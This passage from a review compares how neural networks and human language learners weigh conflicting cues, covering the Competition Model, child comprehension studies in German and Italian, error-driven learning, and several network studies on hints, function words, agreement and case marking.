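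A model with partial knowledge of a question can do better than this. Suppose it gives four options, A to D, probabilities of 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%, and the right answer is B. If a hint doubles the odds of the option it names, a hint to B moves B ahead of A (70 to 45), but a hint to C leaves C behind A (30 to 45), so the model follows the right hint but not the wrong one. It would follow both if a hint multiplied the odds by 10, and neither if hints had no effect. Doubling the odds is correct if the source is right 40% of the time and otherwise names each wrong option equally often, while multiplying them by 10 is correct if the source is right 77% of the time.

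The hint was right for only 239 of the 1,213 training questions (20%), which is no better than guessing among four options. Ignoring it was therefore close to the best rule for those data. If the models are making a mistake, it is applying that rule to hints from better sources.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make the training more selective. In one variant, they shifted the target answers towards the hint as if it had a reliability they had chosen. In another, they used the answer key to correct the model's wrong answers when the hint was right. In both cases the models kept more of their response to right hints, but also to wrong ones. The training program could use the answer key to identify right hints, but the prompt gave the model no way to do so.

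The effect of the training also depended on the hint's position. All training hints came before the question. When test hints came there too, matching Llama's activations removed 93% of its tendency to follow wrong hints, but when they came at the end of the prompt, it removed only 7%. A few attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one place in the text to another, were known to carry hints to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Consistency training had weakened the hint's influence, but these heads could still carry the hint to the answer.

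These results come from two small models that answered with a single letter, and the researchers had not planned the comparison of right and wrong hints in advance. They point to another 2026 study, *Making Bias Non-Predictive* by Wang and colleagues, in which hints were right half the time, and report that its models still performed well when the hint was right. That study rewarded correct answers regardless of the hint, so ignoring a hint that matched the model's own correct answer would not have increased the reward.

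## How do people weigh cues when they learn a language?

Listeners also have to choose when two cues conflict, and their choice depends on their native language. In "The rock kicks the elephant", the rock comes before the verb, but only the elephant is alive. Li and MacWhinney report that native English speakers say the rock is doing the kicking, while native Chinese speakers generally choose the elephant.

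The Competition Model attributes this difference to each cue's validity, which is its availability multiplied by its reliability. Validity is a property of the language, and a linguist can estimate it by counting sentences, without testing listeners. Cue strength is the weight a listener gives the cue. The model's main claim is that validity largely determines strength. In English, the noun before the verb nearly always names the one doing the action, so English speakers should give word order a lot of weight. Word order is a less valid cue in Chinese, so Chinese speakers should give it less weight.

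### Choosing the actor in three languages

*Cue validity and sentence interpretation in English, German, and Italian* (MacWhinney, Bates and Kliegl, 1984) tested this claim on 68 adults in Denver, Rome and Regensburg. An experimenter read each person 81 sentences, each with one verb and two nouns, and asked which noun was the actor, the one doing the action. The sentences covered every combination of four cues with three settings each.

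| Cue | Settings |
|---|---|
| Word order | Noun-verb-noun, verb-noun-noun, noun-noun-verb |
| Agreement | Verb fits only the first noun, only the second, or both |
| Animacy | Only the first noun is an animal, only the second, or both |
| Stress | Speaker emphasises the first noun, the second, or neither |

Many of the sentences were odd, such as "Licks the cow the goat", and the experimenters told people there was no right answer. They combined nouns and verbs at random, so the results couldn't depend on particular pairings, such as a lion with a turtle.

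German has a fifth cue, case marking. Its articles can show whether a noun is the actor or the thing acted on. For example, "the dog" is *der Hund* when it acts and *den Hund* when it is acted on. In a pilot test, Germans always followed clear case marking in simple sentences. MacWhinney and colleagues therefore used only feminine nouns, whose articles are the same in both roles, to see what Germans do without case marking.

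The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each cue accounted for by itself.

| Cue | English | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | 50.0% | 1.4% | Not significant |
| Agreement | 0.9% | 54.0% | 10.4% |
| Animacy | 1.0% | 4.2% | 20.2% |

In sentences like "The pencil are kicking the cows", English speakers thought the pencil was doing the kicking because it came first, while Italians chose the cows because the verb was plural. Stress had little effect, and mostly made Italians and Germans less sure of the usual word order. When agreement didn't show which noun was the actor, Italians chose the first noun in 85% of noun-verb-noun sentences with neutral stress, but in less than 70% if the speaker emphasised either noun.

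The German result for word order is misleading because the analysis measured only how much answers changed from one order to another. Germans chose the first noun about 62% of the time in all three orders, and the analysis couldn't detect a preference that stayed the same. English speakers chose the first noun in noun-verb-noun sentences but tended to choose the second in the other two orders, as if a noun just before the verb had to be the actor and a noun just after it had to be the object. In "Licks the cow the goat", for example, the cow comes right after the verb, so they tended to choose the goat.

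### How good are the estimates of validity?

These results agree with the predictions of MacWhinney and colleagues, who based most of them on descriptions of each language's grammar rather than on sentence counts. They described Italian word order as nearly always available but very unreliable. *Word order, referential expression, and case cues to the acquisition of transitive sentences in Italian* (Abbot-Smith and Serratrice, 2015) reports nearly the reverse, based on 1,624 sentences that Italian mothers said to young children. When a sentence had both an actor and an object, the actor came first 76% of the time. But Italians usually leave out the subject when it's obvious, so the validity of this cue was only 15%.

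Both descriptions imply that Italian word order has low validity and predict that Italians will give it little weight. They differ on whether the cue is often wrong or often missing. The answer also depends on how one defines the cue. A noun directly before the verb was the actor 83% of the time, but the figure falls to 19% if pronouns count too, because Italian object pronouns usually come before the verb.

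Abbot-Smith and Serratrice also object to the 1984 test sentences. The order noun-noun-verb never occurred in their sample, and it is extremely rare or ungrammatical in standard Italian. Italians may have ignored word order in some of the test sentences because they had never learned what those orders meant. Abbot-Smith and Serratrice counted only simple statements to small children, though, so adult conversation may be more varied.

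Multiplying availability by reliability is also only one way to combine them. In an earlier model of how children learn word forms, MacWhinney had each correct use of a cue raise its strength by 0.1 and each incorrect use lower it by 0.2. On average, a cue's strength then changes with each sentence by

change = availability × (0.1 × reliability − 0.2 × (1 − reliability))

A cue that is right less than two-thirds of the time loses strength, however often it appears. The German article *der* would slowly weaken because it has other grammatical uses and is only about 65% reliable as a sign of the actor. Cues A and B from the first section gain 0.036 and 0.028 per sentence. A is still ahead, but by much less than their validities of 0.72 and 0.294 suggest. MacWhinney and colleagues note that nobody had tested the step sizes of 0.1 and 0.2. With fixed steps like these, A would keep its lead indefinitely,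 so the rule can't explain why children's preferences change as they grow up.

### Cue cost

Some cues take more effort to use than others. In the Competition Model, this effort is called cue cost, and it depends on how easily a listener notices the cue and how much the listener has to remember while using it. Case takes little effort because a listener can tell from the word "him" alone that the person it refers to isn't the actor. Agreement takes more effort because the listener has to compare the verb with both nouns.

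In Hungarian, the ending *-t* marks the object, whether the ending is easy or hard to hear. Brandt, Lieven and Tomasello (2016) recount in *German Children's Use of Word Order and Case Marking to Interpret Simple and Complex Sentences* that children learn this ending later after a cluster of consonants, where it is hard to hear, than after a strong vowel.

Effort may also be one reason why agreement mattered less to Germans than to Italians. German nouns form their plurals in many ways, and some don't change at all, so it takes more work to match a noun to its verb. In English, agreement is often just a final "s" that is easy to miss. The 1984 experimenters made it easier to hear by using "is hitting" and "are hitting" instead of "hits" and "hit". English speakers still almost ignored agreement, so it can't be because they failed to hear it in the experiment. But they could have learned not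 to listen for it after a lifetime of hearing barely audible endings.

Abbot-Smith and Serratrice tested how the effort of processing a cue affects comprehension, using made-up verbs with Italian children of about two and a half, three and a half, and four and a half. The youngest understood *Il gatto lo baffa* ("The cat baffs it") better than *Il gatto baffa il cavallo* ("The cat baffs the horse"). The first sentence contains *lo*, a pronoun that can only be an object, and its word order also points to the cat as the actor. But at every age, children found *Lo baffa il gatto* hardest, although it means the same as the first sentence and contains the same pronoun. So a reliable cue that takes little effort to process was not enough. The researchers suggest that two common patterns conflict in this sentence, because a noun after an Italian verb is usually the object, but so is a pronoun before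 it.

Accounting for how hard a cue is to use makes the Competition Model more realistic but also harder to disprove. If people neglect a valid cue, researchers can always say that it was too hard to use. This explanation is informative only if they measure the difficulty separately, as in the Hungarian example, where the ending is the same and only the sounds before it differ.

### What children rely on first

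In the model, according to Li and MacWhinney, a cue's strength depends at first on its availability, because beginners know only the cues they meet often. Later it depends on reliability, and finally on conflict reliability, which is how often a cue is right when it disagrees with another.

Studies of young children support the importance of validity in general. English-speaking two-year-olds who hear "The pencil is kicking the cow" try to make a toy pencil kick, while Italian two-year-olds make the cow kick. In a study of Hebrew speakers, availability had more influence on young children's interpretations, and reliability had more influence on older children's and adults' interpretations.

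For the last stage, Li and MacWhinney cite *The development of sentence comprehension strategies in English and Dutch* (McDonald, 1986), which reports that Dutch-speaking children begin to let the case of a pronoun override word order only after the age of eight. Case is the more reliable cue, but word order is more frequent and usually right, so children rarely hear a sentence that shows they should follow case instead.

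German allows a more detailed test because researchers have counted the cues in what children hear. Dittmar, Abbot-Smith and colleagues analysed 410 sentences in which German mothers described one participant acting on another (*German Children's Comprehension of Word Order and Case Marking in Causative Sentences*, 2008).

| Cue | Availability | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order (first noun is the actor) | 87% | 79% | 68% |
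| Case | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Among the sentences that named both participants, word order and case agreed in 68%, word order was the only cue in 11%, and the two conflicted in 21%. When they conflicted, case was always right.

The researchers then showed children two films side by side of the same action with the same two animals, but with the animals' roles swapped. The child heard a sentence with a made-up verb and pointed to the matching film. In the conflict condition, the children heard sentences like *Den Bären wieft der Tiger*, which means that the tiger is "weefing" the bear, although the bear comes first. Each age group had 16 children, and a child who guessed would be right 50% of the time on average.

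| Age | Cues agree | Word order only | Cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years 7 months | 77% | 50% | 46% |
| 4 years 10 months | 88% | 94% | 35% |
| 7 years 3 months | 98% | 100% | 69% |

In the last column, a correct answer means that the child followed case. Children aged nearly five followed word order in 63% of these trials and case in only 35%. Those who did badly on a separate test of forming plurals followed case only 17% of the time. By seven, children usually followed case, but with far less certainty than German adults showed in the 1984 pilot.

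The two-year-olds' results are hard to explain if each cue has its own weight. They did no better than chance with word order alone, which suggests that they gave word order no weight. If so, their success when the cues agreed must have come from case, and they should also have followed case when the cues conflicted, but they didn't. Dittmar and colleagues conclude that children first learn the typical sentence as a whole, with both cues in place, and only later learn what each cue contributes. The evidence is weak, because each child heard only three sentences of each kind and the difference between 77% and 50% just missed statistical significance.

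### Does availability explain the German delay?

The children who were nearly five do not fit the claimed sequence. They preferred word order to case, although the two cues were equally available and case was more reliable, so neither availability nor reliability can explain their preference.

Dittmar and colleagues propose counting case differently. German marks case with many forms, including *der*, *den*, *er* ("he") and *ihn* ("him"). A child who doesn't yet know that *der* and *er* mark the same case learns nothing about one from hearing the other. The only case forms in the experiment were the articles *der* and *den*, which appeared in 21% of the sentences. If children learn each form separately, that 21% is the availability of case in this test, compared with 87% for word order, and the results fit the sequence.

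Conflicts that can teach a child about these articles are rarer still. In 96% of object-first sentences, at least one participant was a pronoun, usually a very familiar one such as "I" or "you". Most of the others paired a living actor with an inanimate object, so a child could use animacy to tell who was acting. A child had to choose between case and word order with no other help in only about 1% of object-first sentences.

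But the researchers recounted the cue after seeing the results. The right way to count it depends on which forms a child already treats as equivalent, and the original experiment didn't measure that. If the recount is right, children should follow case earlier on the forms they hear most, which others can test.

Brandt and colleagues also used pairs of films to test related predictions, comparing simple sentences with relative clauses such as "the bird that the rabbit pushes". In a sample of 322 relative clauses from adults' speech to children, the actor came before the object only 22% of the time. Case marking was available in 77% of the clauses and, when available, always identified the actor correctly. If children weigh cues separately for each kind of sentence, they should rely on word order less in relative clauses than in simple sentences.

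Without case marking, the three-year-olds took the first noun as the actor in most simple sentences but showed no clear preference in relative clauses. Six-year-olds chose the first noun in both. Choosing the first noun would give the wrong answer for most of the relative clauses in the sample, but all of those clauses contained other evidence of who was doing what, so children may rarely get a chance to notice the mistake.

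When case and word order conflicted, three-year-olds followed each about equally often. Six-year-olds mostly followed case in simple sentences but not reliably in relative clauses, although word order is much less reliable there. If they weighed cues by validity, they would rely on case more in relative clauses. They may rely on it less because it takes more effort to use there. In *Den Vogel schubst jetzt der Hase* ("The rabbit is pushing the bird now"), the first word already shows that the bird is not the actor. In *Der Vogel, den der Hase schubst* ("The bird that the rabbit is pushing"), *der* first marks the bird as the actor, and the child has to revise that interpretation at *den*. Other researchers found that seven-year-olds with better short-term memory understood such clauses better.

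In a third experiment, four- and six-year-olds paid more attention to case on first-person pronouns such as *ich* ("I") than on articles, even when the pronoun came late in the sentence. This fits the idea that children learn case one form at a time, since most of the actors with clear case marking in the sampled relative clauses were personal pronouns. But *ich* and *mich* ("me") are also easier to tell apart than *der* and *den*, which could explain the result equally well. Frequency in general can't explain it, because young German speakers use *der* to mean "he" far more often than *er*, yet case on this kind of *der* gave them no advantage over case on an article.

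Children also seem to have learned word order earlier than processing effort would predict. Case should take less effort because it needs no comparison between words, so they should learn it first. Lindner, in *The development of sentence-interpretation strategies in monolingual German-learning children*, did find that German children relied first on local cues such as case. Dittmar and colleagues object that this analysis didn't directly compare sentences where the cues agreed with sentences where they conflicted. They also suggest that German case isn't especially easy to process, because it appears on the article instead of the noun and forms such as *der* have several meanings.

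### Adults learning an artificial cue system

Children's memory and attention develop during the same years that their use of cues changes, so a late preference for the more reliable cue might reflect maturity more than experience. Experiments with adults help separate the two. In Matessa and Anderson's task from the first section, size was a good cue overall but usually wrong when the cues disagreed. According to Dittmar and colleagues' summary, validity predicted which cues people used early in learning, and conflict reliability did so later.

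Adults therefore go through a similar change when they learn something new, so immaturity can't be the whole explanation. The experiment supports the last step of the sequence better than the first. Li and MacWhinney cite it as evidence that availability matters most at the start, but the early effect was of validity, which already includes reliability. It therefore doesn't show that learners begin by ignoring how often a cue is right.

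Availability still matters in adults. German adults respond faster to sentences whose only cue is highly available than to sentences whose only cue is highly reliable, although they prefer the reliable cue when they have time to decide. Their speed and their final choice may therefore depend on different properties of a cue.

### Cues that learners meet first

People may also favour a cue because they learned it before competing cues. Many languages divide nouns into classes, such as masculine and feminine in French. A French noun's class can often be predicted from its meaning, as with words for men and women, or from its sound, as nouns ending in *-elle* are usually feminine and those ending in *-on* masculine. In experiments from the early 1980s, children up to the age of ten who saw a male alien with the made-up name *podelle* still used the feminine article, *la podelle*.

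In French, a noun's sound and meaning are both very reliable cues to its class. In Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, young children followed sound even when meaning was the more reliable cue, so reliability doesn't explain their preference for sound. In *Competition between phonology and semantics in noun class learning*, Culbertson, Gagliardi and Smith (2017) tested two other explanations. Sounds might be more noticeable than meanings, or children might rely on sounds because they hear words before they know what the words mean.

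Researchers taught 192 English-speaking adults a small artificial language. In one version, all animals had names ending in *-te* and took one word for "the", while all lifeless objects had names ending in *-po* and took another. Both cues were always present and always right, so they were equally valid. The test included animals with names ending in *-po*, so the cues conflicted when learners had to choose an article. Across versions, the researchers changed how noticeable each cue was, for example by marking some nouns at the beginning as well as the end, or by basing the classes on shape or flexibility instead of animacy.

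In a second experiment, learners met one cue before the other. Their choice of cue depended on both how noticeable it was and how early they met it, and they favoured the first cue even when it was less noticeable. Adults had the same preference for early cues, so a special bias towards sound isn't needed to explain children's behaviour.

One explanation is that learners have had more time to gather evidence for an early cue. A child who has heard a word a hundred times before learning its meaning has a hundred examples of the sound cue and none of the meaning cue. The other explanation is that the first cue shapes the learner's categories, and learners are slow to revise these when they get new information.

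Second-language learners often carry over earlier weights similarly. Li and MacWhinney describe a study of Chinese-English bilinguals in which people who had learned English late used their Chinese weights to interpret English sentences, relying more on meaning than on word order. Those who had learned English early either kept the two systems apart or applied English weights to Chinese. People who had learned English as teenagers separated the two languages more clearly than those who had learned it in early childhood, so the effect didn't simply increase with the age of learning.

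### Learning from surprise

Psychologists who study animal learning have a more specific explanation of why an early cue can keep its advantage. In Leon Kamin's experiments of the late 1960s, rats learned that a noise predicted an electric shock. Kamin then added a light, presenting it together with the noise before each shock. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone, although a shock had followed it every time. Kamin called this effect blocking.

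The standard explanation is that animals learn from prediction errors. Because the noise already told the rats that a shock was coming, the shock didn't surprise them, and they had no reason to learn about the light. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula in 1972. In its simplest form, every cue that is present changes in strength by

change = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of the cues present)

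where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 and both cues start at zero. After ten trials with the noise alone, its strength is 0.97. In ten more trials with both cues, only the remaining 0.03 is left to learn, and the two cues share it equally, so the light ends at about 0.01. If the animal had met both cues together from the start, each would have reached 0.5. Yet the light was right ten times out of ten in both cases. A learner who only kept a tally for each cue would rate it equally well either way.

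Jessie Nixon (2020) used this difference in *Of mice and men* to test how people learn speech sounds. Participants who already knew one informative sound cue learned less about a second one, as expected from blocking. In another experiment, people learned better when they heard the sound before they saw its meaning than after it. The order should matter if people learn from errors, because a sound can help to predict a meaning only if it comes first, but not if they only count how often the two occur together.

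Validity is a tally of this sort, and it treats every cue separately, so it can't predict blocking. Learning from errors could also explain why conflict reliability comes to matter late. A listener who always takes the first noun as the actor is right in 79% of the German sentences that name both participants. Those sentences cause no errors, so only the other 21% can change the listener's habits, and case gives the right answer in nearly all of them.

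The same idea may help explain why German children take so long to learn from these sentences. If a child can already work out who is acting from a familiar pronoun or an inanimate object, the right answer is no surprise, and the child learns little about *der* and *den*. This would be an example of blocking in everyday speech, but Dittmar and colleagues' experiments didn't test for it.

### Adjusting to a particular speaker

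Children can also change how they weigh cues within a single session. In *Preschoolers Flexibly Adapt to Linguistic Input in a Noisy Channel*, Yurovsky, Case and Frank (2017) gave preschoolers sentences whose meaning depended on whether the child trusted the sounds or common sense. For example, if someone seems to say that they had "carrots and bees" for dinner, a listener can take the words literally or assume the speaker meant peas.

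In three experiments, the researchers varied the reliability of the sounds and of the child's expectations about the speaker. Four- and five-year-olds adjusted their interpretations accordingly, while the evidence for younger children was less clear. A good estimator would make the same adjustments, because a strange sentence is more likely to be a mishearing if the sound is poor, and more likely to be meant literally if the speaker often says strange things.

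These children were about the same age as the German children who preferred word order to the more reliable case marking. The German children therefore probably didn't prefer word order mainly because they couldn't weigh cues by reliability. The two tasks differ, though, because a child can judge an odd speaker from a few sentences, but has to recognise many forms, such as *der*, *den*, *er* and *ihn*, as one cue before learning how reliable that cue is.

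## Do networks and language learners weigh cues in the same way?

Language learners and networks trained by gradient descent both tend to start with frequent or easy cues and give the most reliable cue its proper weight only later. They may learn in similar ways, or two different processes may happen to produce the same order. Linguists and machine-learning researchers also measure different things, so the comparison has to start by defining the terms.

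### Which terms match

Reliability is the cue measure that matches best between research on networks and research on language learning, because both fields define it the same way. But its value depends on which cases reach the learner. A training program gives a network every example along with its label, whereas a child has to work out what the speaker meant and learns little from a sentence she can't follow.

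*A Theory of Language Learning* (Worden, 2021; written in 1996) offers an explanation for why French speakers weigh cues differently as they grow up. Children under six rely most on subject-verb-object order, but adults rank it only fourth, behind two kinds of agreement and animacy. Worden suggests that young children don't yet understand most of the short pronouns that disturb this order, so they learn from the sentences where it works. Suppose 40% of sentences contain such a pronoun, and word order is right in 20% of those and 90% of the others. Word order is then right in 62% of all sentences, but a child who learns only from the sentences without these pronouns sees it succeed 90% of the time.

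Availability, or how often a cue is present, would apply to networks just as well, but most image experiments include the cue in every image, so they have no results to compare with the linguists' findings on frequent and rare cues.

Cue cost and extractability both include how hard a cue is to detect, whether it is a faint Hungarian ending or a shrunken background. Cue cost also includes the effort of using a cue the listener already knows, such as remembering a noun until the verb arrives, and this effort recurs with every sentence. It may be why German adults can respond fastest to one kind of cue and still prefer another when they have time to decide. An ordinary image classifier does the same computation for every photograph, with no separate mode for quick responses, so after training, a cue that was hard to learn takes no extra effort to use.

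Cue strength and reliance both describe how much a cue affects a learner's answers, and researchers measure both by making cues conflict. Shortcut bias is a network's reliance on a cue minus the best possible classifier's reliance on it. The Competition Model instead compares a cue's strength with its validity, which is not the weight an ideal listener would give it. In the first section, a learner that settled conflicts between A and B by validity was wrong in 92% of them. A child who did the same would fit the Competition Model's account of early learning but still have a large shortcut bias.

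Natural languages also have no core cue, because nobody designed them so that listeners would use one cue instead of another, such as case instead of word order in German. German word order also stays about as reliable throughout a speaker's life. The closest parallel to a shortcut that fails when conditions change is Chinese speakers' reliance on animacy, which becomes misleading when they start to learn English.

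### Does availability set the weight or only the pace?

The Competition Model holds that a cue's strength in a young child depends on its validity. Matessa and Anderson summarise the evidence as showing that validity predicts the order in which children first acquire cues, while conflict reliability usually predicts how adults use them.

Worden explains this timing differently. In his theory, a child learns a general rule for each cue, and the strength of the rule is the cue's reliability. Availability only affects how quickly the child collects examples. If one cue contradicts two others, and their reliabilities are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the child compares

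r₁ × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) with (1 − r₁) × r₂ × r₃

and follows the larger. This is equivalent to the odds rule from the first section, so the child would follow B over A.

Logistic regression behaves as Worden proposes, since availability affects how fast it learns a cue but not the cue's final weight. But its first steps depend on both availability and reliability, much as validity does, so a learner of this kind would also pick up cues in roughly the order of their validity. We therefore can't use the order of acquisition to decide which account is right. Worden wrote that deciding would take "detailed examination" of the data.

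Two experiments could separate the accounts. In the first, each of two cues is right 90% of the times it appears, but one appears in 90% of sentences and the other in 30%, giving validities of 0.81 and 0.27. A learner meets the frequent cue 900 times in 1,000 sentences but needs 3,000 sentences to meet the rare cue as often. If Worden is right, the rare cue should be as strong after 3,000 sentences as the frequent one was after 1,000, and both should eventually reach the same strength. If early strength follows validity, the rare cue should still be much weaker after 3,000 sentences.

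In the other experiment, the cues never appear together during learning, so the learner never sees which is right when they conflict. Suppose A appears in 60% of sentences and is right in 80% of those, while B appears in a different 30% and is right in 98% of those. A test sentence then contains both cues, pointing to different answers. Choosing the cue with the higher validity gives A's answer (0.48 against 0.294), while Worden's rule gives B's, as does logistic regression trained until its weights settle.

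The evidence from German children in the last section doesn't settle the question, but it does show that availability can't be the only thing slowing them down. A learner using the counting rule with ten imaginary observations would rate the articles *der* and *den* above word order after about 38 sentences, given how often each cue appeared and was right in the mothers' sentences. A child who heard ten such sentences a day would reach that point in four days, but German children take years.

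Something else must slow children down. They may not treat *der* and *den* as one cue, or they may learn mainly from sentences that surprise them. Worden expects general rules to form slowly because a child must derive them from many separately learned verbs, but he gives no rate. His idea that children learn from a selected sample makes the theory hard to disprove unless researchers measure which sentences a child understands.

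Larger networks fit Worden's account less well than logistic regression does, because a network that memorises the examples on which a cue is wrong may never switch to the better cue. On the compression account, a later switch isn't always an improvement, since more data can also make it worthwhile to learn a complicated cue that won't hold elsewhere. The German children, by contrast, relied more with age on the cue that is always right.

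### Several weak cues at once

Connectionist models, which are neural networks that cognitive scientists build to imitate human learning, allow a more direct comparison. In *Integrating Distributional, Prosodic and Phonological Information in a Connectionist Model*, Christiansen and Dale (2001) tested whether several imperfect cues together help a network learn grammar. They generated sentences resembling speech to children from a 44-word vocabulary and trained small recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, to predict the next word.

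All networks received pauses, which marked 92% of sentence endings. Some also received information about word length, stress or pitch. In English, a one-syllable word has a 38% chance of being a noun rather than a verb, compared with 76% for a two-syllable word and 92% for a three-syllable word. The stress cue marked every content word, such as a noun or verb, and the pitch cue marked the last word of each utterance.

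The researchers trained ten networks for each of the eight combinations of the three added cues. Networks with added cues predicted the grammar of new sentences significantly better than those without them. Networks with all three cues learned faster than those with one, and differed less from one another at the end of training.

Christiansen and Dale then compared the networks with two-year-olds who had heard sentences like "Find the dog for me", with "the" sometimes replaced by "was" or the nonsense word "gub". The children chose the right picture more often when the grammar was correct and the pause came in a natural place. The networks were given "is" instead of "was", and their noun units were most active after "the", less active after "gub" and least active after "is". Natural pauses also made the noun units more active.

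In another simulation, networks first trained for 100,000 steps on sound cues without words, to imitate what a child hears in the womb. These networks later learned grammar better than networks that skipped this stage. But they also had 50% more training in total, so the improvement may not come from training on sound cues first.

Adding three irrelevant cues, such as whether a word began with a vowel, made no significant difference to the networks that had this early training. This suggests that those networks can tolerate noise, but it is weak evidence that they would resist shortcuts. A shortcut cue predicts the answer most of the time, so training can strengthen a network's reliance on it, which is much less likely with a cue that doesn't predict the answer. The simulations also didn't test which useful cue the networks would follow when two conflicted.

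### Function words as cues to grammar

Function words such as "the", "in" and "is" each tend to appear in particular kinds of phrase. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) confirmed in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* that these words share three properties across 186 languages. A small number of them make up a large share of running text, they connect to a narrower range of word types than content words do, and they usually stand at the edge of a phrase. The median share of function words at a phrase edge was 95%, against 58% for content words.

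They then changed one property at a time in English Wikipedia text and trained a small language model, GPT-2 Small, from scratch on each version. They tested each model on choosing the grammatical sentence from two similar ones, so guessing would score 50%. They changed the test sentences in the same way as the training text and left out pairs that depended on the function word itself. The figures are averages of three training runs.

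| Change to the function words | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
| One word for each class, such as "the" for every article | 70.9% |
| Each word split into ten invented ones | 69.7% |
| Words moved away from phrase edges | 69.7% |
| Each word determined by the word that follows | 67.4% |
| Words shuffled at random among their positions | 67.0% |
| All words deleted | 60.7% |

Two of these changes come close to varying availability and reliability separately. Splitting each function word into ten makes each new word about a tenth as frequent, but the new words still belong to the same kind of phrase. Shuffling keeps the number of function words the same but destroys the link between a word and its kind of phrase. Splitting caused a loss of 3.0 points, and shuffling caused a loss of 5.7. This doesn't show that reliability matters more than availability, because a tenfold reduction in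 availability isn't comparable to a near-total loss of reliability.

Yang and colleagues also argue that frequency matters more than position at a phrase edge. The accuracies don't clearly support this, since splitting the words and moving them each lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. Using one word per class, which makes the remaining words more frequent, lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, and the drop was not quite significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that a function word has to be common enough to learn but distinct enough to be informative.

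To measure reliance, the researchers deleted the function words from the test sentences only. The model trained on ordinary English lost the most accuracy, and the models trained on shuffled words, or on words determined by the next word, lost the least. So the models relied less on function words that had been poor guides to structure in training, which is broadly what the Competition Model predicts for people. But this was a suppression test, so it doesn't show what the models would do if a function word conflicted with another cue.

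### Which noun does the verb agree with?

English verb agreement offers learners a shortcut. In "the dog barks", the verb agrees with its subject, which is also the nearest noun before it, so a learner could match the verb to the nearest noun instead of the subject. The two rules give different answers in "the dogs in the park bark", but such sentences are uncommon. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, asked whether a learner who never heard such a sentence could still find the right rule. Their idea is that "dog" goes with "bark" more often than "park" does, so a learner could notice which noun tends to go with which verb and infer the structure from that.

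Researchers trained small transformers on sets of 9,600 invented sentences. Within each sentence, the nouns were either all singular or all plural, so agreeing with the subject, the nearest noun or the first noun always gave the same verb form. The researchers varied how predictable a verb's subject was by giving its rth most common subject a probability proportional to 1/r^α. At α = 0, all 30 permitted nouns were equally likely. At α = 1.4, the most common one appeared about 41% of the time.

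The hardest test used new pairings of subject and verb, with other nouns of the opposite number on both sides of the subject, as in "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts". Accuracy was poor when α was low or high, but nearly perfect around 1.4. With low α, the models could handle new pairings but followed the wrong noun when the nouns differed in number. With high α, they chose the right noun for familiar pairings but didn't generalise well to new ones, probably because they had learned particular pairs. So a word-to-word cue that is too reliable can become a shortcut that lets the learner do without the general rule.

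Hobbs and McCoy then measured the same quantity in 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from adults' speech to English-speaking children. The best fit was α = 1.43, close to the models' optimum of 1.4. They caution against giving the match much weight, because the models learned from only 40 nouns and 40 verbs, and nobody knows whether the optimum would be the same with a realistic vocabulary. Children also make agreement errors despite hearing speech with this supposedly favourable pattern. The simulation shows that the strategy can work but doesn't establish that children use it.

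### Agents that drop the marker

So far the learners have only interpreted cues, but speakers can also change how available and reliable a cue is. Many languages mark an object more often when a listener could mistake it for the actor. Spanish, for instance, puts *a* before an object that is a person but not before one that is a film.

*Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2025) tested whether this pattern would develop between networks. The study followed experiments in which Smith and Culbertson taught an artificial language to more than 300 people. The language allowed subject-object-verb or object-subject-verb order, and marking the object was optional. Half of the 20 things the networks talked about could be either actor or object, and the other half could only be objects.

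Each agent first learned from examples. In the version closest to the human experiment, 60% of the sentences put the subject first and 60% had a marker. After this training, the agents roughly reproduced both proportions. Pairs of agents then took turns describing scenes, and both received a reward based on how well the listener recovered the meaning. The researchers ran 50 pairs for each language.

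People tended to add markers when they communicated with a simple chatbot. When the neural network agents communicated, they dropped markers and came to put the subject first nearly every time, which made word order a reliable cue. Like people, the agents kept slightly more markers where the roles were ambiguous, but the effect of ambiguity on marking was small, with a regression coefficient of 0.25, compared with 3.43 for its effect on word order.

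To check whether the agents had simply exaggerated the majority order, Lian and colleagues used two languages in which both orders were equally common and 67% of sentences had markers. The agents still dropped markers, and they came to prefer whichever order put the marked noun first. They again kept more markers in ambiguous sentences. The analysis left out sentences that broke the language's grammar, which made up about 10% of sentences before communication and 21% to 25% after it.

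The agents didn't selectively mark ambiguous nouns until they communicated, which agrees with Smith and Culbertson's finding that learning alone doesn't reliably produce the human pattern. A network trained only to label photographs is under no pressure to communicate, because no listener depends on which cue it uses. Comparing it with a person in conversation would therefore confuse a difference in how they learn with a difference in their tasks.

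### What limits the comparison

These networks also went through their training data several times. Hobbs and McCoy's models made four passes, Christiansen and Dale's about five, and the function-word models ten. Repetition makes it easier to memorise the cases where a shortcut fails, and a child rarely hears the same sentence repeated in the same situation. Memorised exceptions are therefore a more plausible explanation for why a shortcut persists in a network than for why one persists in a child.

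People and agents also differ in prior knowledge. The people in the marking experiments knew that a baker can act and a cake can't, and people tend to mention living things first. The agents started with random weights and could learn which nouns were likely to act only from the artificial language. This lets researchers study the language's statistics without the influence of animacy, but a difference in behaviour between people and agents may come from what people already knew.

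Children and networks can weigh features differently even on a carefully matched task. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught new object categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network with 20 random starting points. Size, shape or pattern defined each category, and the learners saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs. In one condition, the two objects in a pair matched closely, which made the relevant feature easier to spot. With one labelled pair in that condition, children scored 100% on shape and 69% on size, while the network scored 53% on shape and 91% on size.

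The preferences are clearly opposite, but the children and the network didn't get quite the same information. The children saw each pair once, for six seconds, and with unlabelled pairs they heard only "Look at these!" The network trained for 200 passes, and for unlabelled pairs it received information about whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The task was also visual, and it varied which feature defined a category, not how often a cue was present or correct.

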